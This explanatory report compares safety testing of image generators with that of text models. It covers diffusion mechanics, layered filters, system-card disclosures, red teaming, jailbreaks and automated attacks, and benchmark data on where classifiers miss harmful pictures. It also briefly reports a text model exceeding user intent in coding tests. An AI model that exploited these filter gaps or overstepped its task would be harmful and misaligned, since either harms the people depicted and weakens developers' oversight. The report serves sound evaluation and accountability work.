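# Why safety evaluations of image generators lag behind those of text models

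## How image generators are built, guarded and tested

An image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures from a written request, with or without an uploaded image. The first modern systems appeared in the mid-2010s and drew small, crude scenes. By 2022 the best systems, including OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion, made pictures that came close to photographs and human-drawn art. Use has since grown, and OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people create 4 billion pictures a week with its products.

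Some of what people ask for is harmful or illegal, so developers add safeguards to their image generators and test whether they hold. They do the same for text models, the chatbots that answer in writing. The testing of image generators might be weaker in some respects, and for various reasons. Developers might publish fewer results for pictures. The person or program that scores a picture might make more mistakes than one that scores a paragraph. Tests might leave out some harms altogether, or the law might keep testers from looking for them.

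### From noise to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. Engineers train one on pictures with captions, mostly from the web. They mix random noise into each picture, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and have a neural network estimate the noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. If x₀ is the original picture and ε the noise, the network receives

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

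where ᾱ_t falls from about 1 (a clean picture) to about 0 (pure static) as the step number t rises. Training adjusts the network to make the squared difference between its estimate and the true ε as small as possible.

A network that can estimate the noise in a picture can also generate pictures. The software starts from random static, has the network estimate the noise, removes part of it and repeats, often for tens of steps. At every step the network also receives the user's request, which a language component has turned into a list of numbers. Many systems run each step twice, with and without the request, and exaggerate the difference between the two estimates so that the picture matches the request more closely. To save computation, most models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

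The starting static is random, so the same request normally gives a different picture each time. A tester who gets one harmless picture has not shown that the next one will be harmless.

### Image models inside chatbots

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It described the change in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025); a system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what it found. According to the addendum, DALL·E was a diffusion model, while the new generator was autoregressive, meaning it built a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word. Google also based an image generator on a chat model, Gemini 3 Flash, as Google DeepMind described in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026). The generator, popularly known as Nano Banana 2, accepts up to 14 images per request, according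 to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*.

In products like ChatGPT Images 2.0, the user talks to a chat model, and the instructions used to make the picture may differ considerably from what the user typed. Its "thinking" mode can search the web and expand a short request into a detailed plan before it draws. OpenAI also trained this mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

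Users can also upload their own photographs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, keeps people in uploaded photos more recognisable than before and is more likely to preserve earlier changes over several rounds of editing. Fully testing such a product therefore requires conversations and photographs as well as single typed requests.

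### The path of one request

OpenAI compares every upload to ChatGPT, including photos that users want edited, with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), using software from the child-protection organisation Thorn. OpenAI stated in 2025 that when a match is confirmed, it rejects the file, bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. A second program screens for uncatalogued CSAM.

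A prompt filter checks the request and can refuse it before any image is generated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that first compares the request with company policy. A second model then examines the user's photo and the request together, because a harmless photo and harmless words can combine into a malicious edit.

An image generator's training acts as a safeguard while it produces an image. Developers filter explicit pictures out of the training data, then train the model further to avoid prohibited content. Google DeepMind lists data filtering, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new examples) and reinforcement learning from feedback among its measures.

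Once the ski picture is finished, an output classifier checks it and can block it before the user sees it. Classifiers commonly produce scores. OpenAI's free moderation model, for example, returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm (*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, OpenAI, 2026). A developer can choose the threshold score at which pictures are blocked, and a lower threshold blocks more of them. In *RISE*, a study of automated attacks on image generators, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for sexual content at 0.05 in their strict test system and 0.85 in a permissive one.

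Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. To detect biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. In November 2026 the company added a warning for people who look for child sexual abuse material in ChatGPT. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, and repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

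The request about the friend on the ski slope should pass every layer, but each layer can also stop a harmless request. OpenAI measured this trade-off in 2025 on requests from hired testers. When it added the chat model's own refusals to the other filters, the share of safe results rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, but the score for not refusing acceptable requests fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

Most of these layers disappear when a model leaves the developer's servers. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The prompt filter and the output classifier are separate programs, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. The developer has no accounts to monitor. Only the effects of training remain in the weights, and fine-tuning can change those too.

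Users can add filters back to a downloadable model. Kharlapenko and colleagues did this with Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2-klein-9B, placing OpenAI's moderation model around it. They report, however, that most research on attacks has used open models, and that the methods they examined were usually trained against models with no outside filters. Such results describe the model without filters and are a poor guide to a commercial product.

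### The harms testers look for

The exact rules differ from company to company, but tests draw on much the same stock of harms:

- Sexual content, meaning nudity and sexual acts.
- Nonconsensual intimate imagery: sexual or nude pictures of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent.
- CSAM. Possession is a crime in most places around the world, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out, though countries treat synthetic images differently.
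- Graphic violence. OpenAI's 2025 rules generally allowed violence in art and fiction and aimed to stop photorealistic gore in certain contexts.
- Hate, such as pictures that dehumanise an ethnic or religious group. The same rules allowed hateful symbols for criticism or teaching.
- Self-harm, including pictures that encourage it or give instructions.
- Deception with realistic fakes, for example a photograph of a political event that never happened.
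- Biased depiction, such as a model that draws nearly every doctor as a white man.

Measuring sex bias in an image generator takes many pictures. OpenAI requested pictures of people without stating their sex and found that 79% of the individuals from 4o image generation were male, compared with 86% from DALL·E 3. Image generators can also draw instructions, so they share some dangers with text models. A bioweapons expert reviewed pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 and judged a limited number accurate enough that they might help a novice, and OpenAI set its safeguards accordingly.

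Developers do not always sort their results along these lines. In its figures for Images 2.5, OpenAI gives sexual content its own category but places compromising depictions of real people under "other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the system, so readers cannot tell how often nonconsensual intimate imagery gets through. For Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind lists the Gemini family's general safety policies, which include bad medical advice but have no separate entry for intimate pictures of real people.

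### Photographs of real people

A woman uploads a photograph of herself in a coat and asks to see herself in swimwear because she is thinking of buying some. A former partner uploads the same photograph with the same words. The finished pictures may also be identical, but only the second edit wrongs her, because she never agreed to it. A more accurate classifier would not help, since neither the request nor the photograph shows whether she consented. A tester who scores finished pictures has the same difficulty.

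Developers use rules as a substitute for checking consent, and the harm that weak rules allow became clear when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, undressed people in photographs at users' request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the company applies stricter limits when a conversation contains images of real people, especially on nudity and graphic violence. If such a limit covers swimwear, it protects a woman from a former partner who wants swimwear pictures of her, but it also blocks her own request for them. OpenAI offered public figures an opt-out, which at least gives the company a record of who objects.

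Age is easier to judge because a photograph gives some evidence of it. When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, it barred edits to realistic photographs of children and used a classifier to sort uploads into three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. Its engineers tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children, so it found 97% of the children in a test set but mislabelled some adults.

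Photo editing also makes tests harder to assemble. Testers need photographs, so they have to either find people who agree to have their pictures used in attempts at abusive edits or use invented faces, and filters may respond differently to those.

### Red teaming, benchmarks, judges and success rates

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developers can find and fix the failures. For 4o image generation, OpenAI recruited outside testers through its own network and the company Scale AI to try to get around the safeguards. It also used software to write thousands of test conversations, with and without uploaded images.

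A benchmark is a fixed set of requests that testers put to different models in the same way so that they can compare the results. These requests can come from red teaming. OpenAI, for example, turned thousands of its testers' conversations into an automated test that it could run again. But Kharlapenko and colleagues report that commercial developers often block the particular requests that once worked. A good score on old requests is then weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones.

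A person or model has to judge whether each picture breaks the rule. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI used a model that judged each picture ten times and took the consensus. Kharlapenko and colleagues had people sort about 1,300 pictures into three groups (no or weak violation, borderline, explicit violation) and counted only the explicit violations as failures. Counting the borderline pictures too would have produced more failures from the same set.

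The attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a prohibited result, but studies differ in what they count as an attempt. Kharlapenko and colleagues generate three pictures for each request and count the request as successful if at least one picture is prohibited. If each picture independently had a 5% chance of being prohibited, the success rate would be 5% per picture but about 14% (1 − 0.95³) per request.

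The denominator matters just as much when a developer reports how often its filters fail. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 on requests it had designed to produce violations. In the standard mode, the judge found 685 violations among 3,112 pictures, and the prompt and image checks together missed 27 of them. In thinking mode, it found 464 among 6,944, and the checks missed 58. As a share of all pictures, the misses were 0.9% in the standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode, which makes the two look equally safe. As a share of violations, they were 3.9% and 12.5%. Thinking mode produces violating pictures far less often, but the checks miss a larger share of them.

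## What developers disclose about testing text and image models

OpenAI published the counts behind both percentages for ChatGPT Images 2.0, so readers can calculate them. Google's card for Nano Banana 2 contains no safety figures.

The belief that image generators lag behind text models in safety dates back to at least 2024. *ART*, a paper from that year on automated red teaming for image generators, stated that developers had designed most safeguards for generative models with large language models in mind. Commercial image generators have since gained several layers of filters, so this describes older systems. System cards provide newer evidence, but they contain only what companies chose to publish.

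### Five features of a strong test

A company can test a model heavily and still leave outsiders unable to judge the result. Five features make a test easier to trust, and a reader can look for each of them in a system card:

- A published protocol. The developer describes the requests, the scoring and the number of attempts well enough for others to interpret the result, and ideally to repeat the test.
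- Outside testing before release. People who do not work for the developer try the model while there is still time to fix it.
- A shared benchmark with fixed scoring. Several developers use it and score the results by the same rule.
- Adversaries who adapt, with a stated budget. Testers change their approach after a failure, as a determined user would, and report how many attempts they had. Without the budget, a low success rate may only mean that they gave up early.
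- A result that can stop a release. The developer names in advance a result that would delay the model or require stronger safeguards.

Each run of the automated search by Kharlapenko and colleagues could call the image generator up to 2,500 times to find promising approaches, and a later phase had up to 1,500 calls to apply the best ones. The researchers left out Midjourney, a popular image generator, because it has no public programming interface suitable for controlled tests.

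### The cards side by side

OpenAI and Google publish cards for both text and image models, so readers can compare the two kinds of testing within one company.

OpenAI's system cards for text models cover a wide range of safety topics. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, safeguards, and threat modelling (working out who might misuse a model and how). *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, deals more with everyday use. It has sections on jailbreaks (requests phrased to get around safeguards), jailbreaks spread over several turns of a conversation, and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). Other sections cover HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of answers to medical questions, and mental-health conversations with adversarial simulated users.

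Outside organisations have also tested OpenAI's text models before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so with GPT-5 in 2025.

The table compares these text models with three image products. "Not disclosed" means the card does not mention the practice, though the company may have followed it anyway. "Not done" means the company's description of the test rules out the practice.

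| Feature | OpenAI's text models | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | Separate tests for jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection | Counts, scoring method and catch rate of each layer; requests not disclosed | Percentages by type of harm and significance tests; requests and counts not disclosed | Kinds of test named; methods and safety results not disclosed |
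| Outside testing before release | Yes, for GPT-5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Shared benchmark | HealthBench, for medical answers | Not disclosed for safety | Not disclosed for safety | Used for picture quality; not disclosed for safety |
| Adversaries who adapt, with a budget | Adversarial simulated users in mental-health tests | Not done in the published test, which repeated the same requests | Not done in the published test, which used a fixed set | Human red teaming; budget not disclosed |
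| Result that can stop a release | Thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement | Precautions for biology; not disclosed for other image harms | Thresholds for biology and cybersecurity; not disclosed for other image harms | Thresholds for severe risks, judged mainly from a related chat model |

OpenAI used to write more about the people who tested its image tools for safety failures. Its 2025 addendum on 4o image generation described outside testers, and its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on a video generator, has a section on red teaming. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no red teaming section. OpenAI may still hire outside testers for its image models without reporting it, or it may now rely on automated tests. The bioweapons expert who reviewed pictures from Images 2.0 could have been an outsider, but OpenAI does not name the person's employer.

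Google's model card for Nano Banana 2 mentions human red teaming. According to Google DeepMind, specialist teams looked for weaknesses across its policies. Evaluators from outside the development team also assessed the model independently, though they may work for Google.

In the same card, Google compares the quality of competing models' pictures in detail but does not report how often Nano Banana 2 produces a prohibited picture. Human raters saw pictures from different models side by side, and Google turned their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Nano Banana 2 scored 1,079 for overall preference with its thinking and search features on, and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 scored 1,047. On the usual Elo scale, a 32-point gap means raters would prefer Google's picture about 55% of the time. The table also includes xAI's Grok Imagine and ByteDance's Seedream, covers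 how well the models draw infographics, and gives a margin of error for every score.

The image generator's card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the chat model on which Google built the generator, for more detail on content safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers them to a third card, for Gemini 3 Pro, for its safety policies and its approach to evaluation. The Flash card includes results from automated safety tests, but they are for the chat model, and Google reports them as changes from another model's score.

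Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* presents its automated results in the same way and notes that they do not come from human evaluation or red teaming. A two-point improvement could take a model from 97% to 99% or from 60% to 62%, and readers cannot tell which from the change alone. OpenAI's image cards are more informative on this point than Google's text cards, so disclosure differs more between the two companies than between text and image models.

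### What the figures for Images 2.5 can show

OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, on requests it had designed to produce prohibited pictures. A prohibited picture got past the safeguards on 1.09% of requests to Sunburst and 1.41% of requests to Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI's statistics do not rule out chance as the explanation for the lower rates.

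The company used McNemar's test, which suits two models that receive the same requests. Requests on which both models fail, or both succeed, drop out. Suppose that b requests defeat only the old model and c defeat only the new one, with n = b + c. If the two models were equally safe, each of the n requests would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is then

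p = 2 · Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

with a maximum of 1. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. None of the differences in prohibited pictures that reached the user met that standard, either overall or for any type of harm.

Small samples are part of the reason safety evaluations of image generators lag behind those of text models. For sexual content, the failure rate fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst. OpenAI does not give the number of requests, but the smallest set that fits all the published percentages has 193. In a set of that size, failures fell from four pictures to one. Even in the most favourable case, where the older model also failed on the one request that Sunburst failed, an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.25, which is not statistically significant.

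Both versions of Images 2.5 had a failure rate of 0.00% for extremism, but the percentages for that category are consistent with a test of as few as 39 requests. A model that failed on 7% of such requests would have about a 6% chance of handling 39 of them without a failure.

Sunburst's safeguards did worse on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing than their overall figure. In that category, they blocked 10.2% of requests and let a prohibited picture through on 2.86%. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced a prohibited picture, the safeguards missed about 22% of violations in this category, compared with 0.6% for sexual content. OpenAI's filters seem to be much better at recognising nudity than pictures that help someone commit a crime, although the estimate for wrongdoing may rest on only seven missed pictures.

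OpenAI's April card for Images 2.0 gave raw counts and showed how much each layer caught. Its September card left both out but added results by type of harm, significance tests and a short statement of limitations. OpenAI warns there that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply only to the fixed set of requests and the versions it tested.

That warning matters because the products change quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, two months after Images 2.5, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for the new version. In the same month, Google moved its Google Pics app to Nano Banana 2.1, which makes more precise edits (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*). More precise edits are also useful for faking compromising photos, so the older model's test results may not apply to the new one.

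Some tests do not appear separately in the published results. OpenAI mentions running several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but neither of its two image cards has a separate row for them.

OpenAI has been more open about one of its tools against such material. In November, it published a model card for a CSAM image classifier (OpenAI, 2026). The card covers offline tests, live tests, trials by partner organisations and performance across demographic groups, and explains how the company chose the version it released. Rodriguez and colleagues call this a rare move in a field where platforms have depended on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers, whose makers were reluctant to be the first to disclose such details. Secrecy about image safety thus predates image generators and extends beyond the companies that make them.

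### Which results can stop a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High, the lower of the framework's two thresholds, needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

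The framework also applies to image generators, and OpenAI's reasoning about them changed within five months. In April 2026, OpenAI argued that Images 2.0 posed no meaningful risk in cybersecurity or self-improvement because an image model cannot write and run code as those dangers require. To test for biological risks, it asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. It also built a set of 772 pictures to test the model that screens for biological content. OpenAI reported that the screening model's precision (the share of flagged pictures that are true violations) and recall (the share of true violations that are flagged) were comparable to those of its text systems, but the card gives neither figure.

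By September, OpenAI applied the argument about code only to self-improvement. For biology and cybersecurity, it gave Images 2.5 existing tests for language models and had it draw the answers. Each picture had to include a scratchpad showing the model's reasoning and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the final answer. Neither version reached the High threshold in either area, but OpenAI still applied the biological safeguards for a High model.

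This method tests image models on the same questions as text models, which makes the evaluation more rigorous. But it measures what a model knows, and making a fake nude of a classmate does not require a knowledgeable model. OpenAI does not say what failure rate for sexual content, hate or depictions of real people would have led it to hold back Images 2.5.

Google relied on tests of a related model to assess its image generator, Nano Banana 2. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its most capable model, reached none of the Critical Capability Levels, the danger thresholds in Google's own framework. The company's assessments suggested that Nano Banana 2 would perform similarly, so it concluded that the image generator was unlikely to reach those levels either. This inference is reasonable for knowledge of weapons or hacking, but it does not cover the harms that come from drawing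 and editing, because those depend on abilities that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answers in text, does not have.

### What the laws require

Laws on advanced AI set similar priorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes their capability thresholds and the mitigations they apply based on their assessments. When they release a new model of this size, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law therefore requires disclosure about three of the five features (the protocol, outside testing and the results that trigger stronger safeguards), but only for catastrophic risk.

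SB 53 defines that risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Fake nude pictures of 100,000 people would not qualify, because they are separate incidents and involve none of those actions, though an accurate diagram of a weapon might.

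New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on catastrophic harm. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, leaves more room to consider image harms. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign must always assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A flood of fake news photographs might count as manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which could include sexual pictures of real people. The chapter places no such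 duties on an image generator below the threshold, even if many people use it.

Other laws ban some of these pictures, but those bans do not require developers to publish how they tested their image models.

### The argument from severity

There is a good case for spending more on testing text models. The worst plausible outcomes, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, would come through written instructions and working code. They may be unlikely, but a small chance of thousands of deaths can outweigh a near-certainty of lesser harms, and an epidemic can't be undone. Few specialists can judge whether a protocol for growing a virus would work, so it makes sense to have them examine the models most likely to produce one.

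OpenAI reported in July 2026 that two versions of GPT-5.6 could find software vulnerabilities and parts of the programs needed to exploit them, but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. In separate tests of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended. An image generator that only returns a picture has no comparable way of acting on its own.

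Image harms are already happening on a large scale. Grok's edits of real people's photographs had victims, whereas an engineered epidemic is still a forecast. People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products. If one in a million were an abusive picture of a real person, that would be 4,000 a week. Each would injure someone separately, so the total would never meet a threshold designed for single catastrophes.

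The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Severity is a good reason to have biologists test text models first, but testing for sexual images of real people calls for different testers, such as people who work with victims of image abuse, and hiring them takes no biologist away from other work. Severity also justifies spending more on some tests than others, but it doesn't explain or justify a company's decision to withhold the result of a safety test it has run on an image model, since publishing a figure takes very little effort.

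Text models are also an imperfect standard of comparison. Google DeepMind reports automated safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro without giving the scores themselves. Developers' conclusions about text models also need the kind of scrutiny that METR gave Anthropic's reporting on the risks of its Claude models.

An image generator could be tested as well as text models are and still be poorly tested. Outside reviewers can closely examine a company's conclusions only if the company makes specific claims about risk and shares its evidence. The cards for Images 2.0, Images 2.5 and Nano Banana 2 mention no such review.

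## How well prompt filters and output classifiers work

Outsiders cannot inspect the filters inside ChatGPT or Gemini, but they can test filters that anyone can download or rent, or send requests to a finished product and count its refusals. Research groups have done both since 2024, and the filters they tested vary widely in quality. On one set of harmful pictures, the best classifier caught 86% and the worst 4%.

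### Filters that read the request

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes about a millisecond to run, and anyone can see why it refused a request. But a list that contains "breast" also blocks a request for a leaflet about breast cancer screening. A harmful request passes if it uses none of the listed words, so an English list doesn't catch requests in Portuguese.

A text classifier learns from examples instead. Engineers train a small language model, often a version of Google's BERT from 2018, on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The model then scores each new request between 0 and 1. It can learn that a word is harmless in some contexts, but it tends to do badly on kinds of harm missing from its training examples.

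Some filters compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a filter can store the embeddings of prohibited concepts and measure how close a new request comes to each of them. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If u is the embedding of the request and v that of a prohibited concept, then

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

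A prompt filter can represent the request and each prohibited concept as lists of numbers, then compute the cosine similarity between them. The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The filter refuses the request if its similarity to any prohibited concept exceeds a threshold. This method catches synonyms that a word list would miss.

Large language models can follow written rules and take the whole conversation into account, which matters when a user builds up a picture over several messages. However, they are slower. *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark that Jin, Weng and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, timed Meta's safety model Llama Guard 3 at about 1.4 seconds per request and a classifier based on BERT at 18 milliseconds.

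### Classifiers that look at the picture

Nudity detectors search a picture for exposed body parts. The free detector NudeNet labels each part it finds and gives the label a confidence score, and whoever runs it decides which labels and scores count as a violation. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on defending image generators, counts a picture as unsafe if the confidence exceeds 0.5 for any of nine labels, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies. An ordinary beach photograph could fail that test. Nudity detectors also don't detect swastikas or faked news events.

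Many other classifiers use CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds pictures and captions in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog is close to the words "a dog". The safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion calculates the cosine similarity between the finished picture and 17 fixed phrases for prohibited concepts, as *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains. Another popular classifier, Q16, compares the picture with two learned embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. These classifiers are fast but hard to adapt to a different policy, because a developer has to choose new concepts or train the classifier again.

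A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, so a developer can give it a written policy along with the picture. *LlavaGuard* (2024) introduced an open model of this kind. A developer can edit LlavaGuard's policy to suit a country where cannabis is legal or one where it is illegal.

The wording of the instructions has a large effect, as Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, showed with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

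F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4V scored 0.61 when it was asked only whether a picture was safe, and 0.71 when it was also given a definition of the prohibited content and told to set aside its own.

Vision-language models were also expensive. Checking 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. At that price, a company that handles 4 billion pictures a week would pay about $80 million a week to check them. Newer models cost less, but speed still matters when a user is waiting. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on moderation for children, reports that LlavaGuard takes more than four seconds per image, and Jin and colleagues measured over 12 seconds on their equipment.

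Several of these classifiers handle text inside pictures poorly. A slogan can make a harmless drawing hateful. *KidsNanny* reports that the developers of ShieldGemma 2, Google's open image classifier, explicitly left this problem out of its scope. *Is Safety Checker Still Safe?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of pictures with concealed offensive text and proposes an extension to Stable Diffusion's checker that detects such text without further training. The problem has grown since image generators became able to draw legible text.

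### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless pictures but lets more violations through. Small differences in a picture can change the result near the threshold. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), NudeNet's confidence was 0.77 for clean images and fell to 0.68, 0.51 and 0.25 as the noise increased. With the threshold of 0.7 used in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, only the score of 0.77 would count as a violation. With a threshold of 0.5, only the score of 0.25 would pass.

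A detector with good average accuracy can still flag many harmless requests. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) describes a detector that works while the picture is being generated and was about 90% accurate on requests to three versions of Stable Diffusion. When set to catch 95% of violations, it wrongly flagged about 19% of harmless cases. This false-positive rate also depended heavily on the type of harm. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 2% for hate and 58% for illegal activity.

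A false-alarm rate of 19% would be disastrous in a popular product, because most requests are harmless. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, r the filter's recall and f its false-alarm rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, the filter would catch 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and refuse about 190,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.5% of its refusals would be correct. A company that wants to keep its customers has a strong reason to choose a higher threshold and miss more harmful requests, although an app for young children might reasonably choose a lower one.

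Some classifiers sort pictures into levels, and a developer must decide which levels to block. The nudity classifier in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), for example, has four, from neutral to high. Such choices change the results. When *No Safe Dose* (2026) applied four safety classifiers to the same generated pictures, the share classified as unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, partly because the classifiers' policies and strictness differed. Researchers use many of the same classifiers to score their experiments, so the choice of classifier affects published results too.

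### Filters against human labels

Jin and colleagues compared prompt filters and output classifiers on data that people had labelled. They collected 10,000 harmless requests from real users, 3,750 harmful requests and 2,000 recorded jailbreaks. To test the output classifiers, they generated pictures with ten image generators and had people sort them, which left 6,000 harmless pictures and 5,439 harmful ones.

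The human labels were necessary because older ones were unreliable. I2P, a widely used collection of requests for testing image generators, is supposed to contain inappropriate requests, but the annotators judged 36.3% of them harmless or irrelevant to the safety of image generators. They assigned another 35.1% to copyright, a category the original labels lacked.

The table gives the share of harmful items that each safeguard caught (its recall) and the share of harmless items that it wrongly flagged.

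| Safeguard | Tested on | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Requests | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier, based on BERT | Requests | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| Microsoft Azure moderation | Requests | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| Google moderation | Requests | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | Requests | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | Requests | 76.6% | 6.7% |
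| GPT-4o | Requests | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| Q16, based on CLIP | Pictures | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Multihead Detector, based on CLIP | Pictures | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Microsoft Azure moderation | Pictures | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | Pictures | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| LlavaGuard | Pictures | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | Pictures | 86.4% | 2.9% |

OpenAI's moderation model missed more than half of the harmful requests, but a lower threshold would have caught many more of them. The model had a 93% chance of giving a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, the best result of any prompt filter in the comparison.

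On pictures, the same probability was 50%, no better than chance, so no threshold would have made the model useful on that set. This is direct evidence that the safeguard worked much better for text than for images. However, the test pictures covered many kinds of harm, and the model may not have been built to recognise all of them in pictures.

GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. As a prompt filter it refused over half of the harmless requests, but as an output classifier it caught most harmful pictures and made few false alarms. One likely reason is that a request gives only a rough idea of what the picture will contain, while a classifier can examine the finished picture directly. The two datasets differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they are evidence against the idea that pictures are always harder to judge than text. Adding examples to GPT-4o's instructions reduced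 its false alarms on requests from 54.8% to 28.7%, while its recall fell only from 90.8% to 86.7%.

The averages hide large differences between types of harm. OpenAI's moderation model caught 70% of sexual requests but only 16% of requests for disinformation and 4% of requests for harassment. GPT-4o caught over 90% in all three categories, but it also raised many false alarms. Companies can now use much stronger models than GPT-4o as filters, so these results are more useful for comparing kinds of filter than for judging the latest products.

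### Unfamiliar pictures

Older classifiers were trained mostly on photographs, and generated pictures can look quite different. Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 pictures, some from the web and some from image generators. Stable Diffusion's own checker for sexual content had an F1 score of 0.83 on web pictures and 0.73 on generated ones. Several classifiers recognised nudity in photographs but often missed it in pictures with an artistic style.

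Hateful pictures were harder to detect than sexual ones. The average F1 score for sexual pictures was close to 0.8, but no classifier scored above 0.53 on hateful ones. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful pictures and flagged 17% of the harmless ones in that category. GPT-4V missed only 14% but flagged 43% of the harmless ones. Both missed some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols. Recognising an antisemitic caricature takes much more background knowledge than recognising an exposed body part.

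The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on their own labelled pictures, including many generated ones. The resulting classifier, PerspectiveVision, had the best overall results on five datasets from other sources and resisted deliberate distortions better. This suggests that some of the other classifiers' weakness came from outdated training data, which developers can replace.

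A classifier that recognises nudity in one scene can miss it in another. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to generate 36,000 prohibited pictures, varying the harmless parts of the scene, and gave them to classifiers that included GPT-4o and Gemini. The classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual pictures. General-purpose models therefore still had substantial gaps in detection, although they understand context much better than NudeNet.

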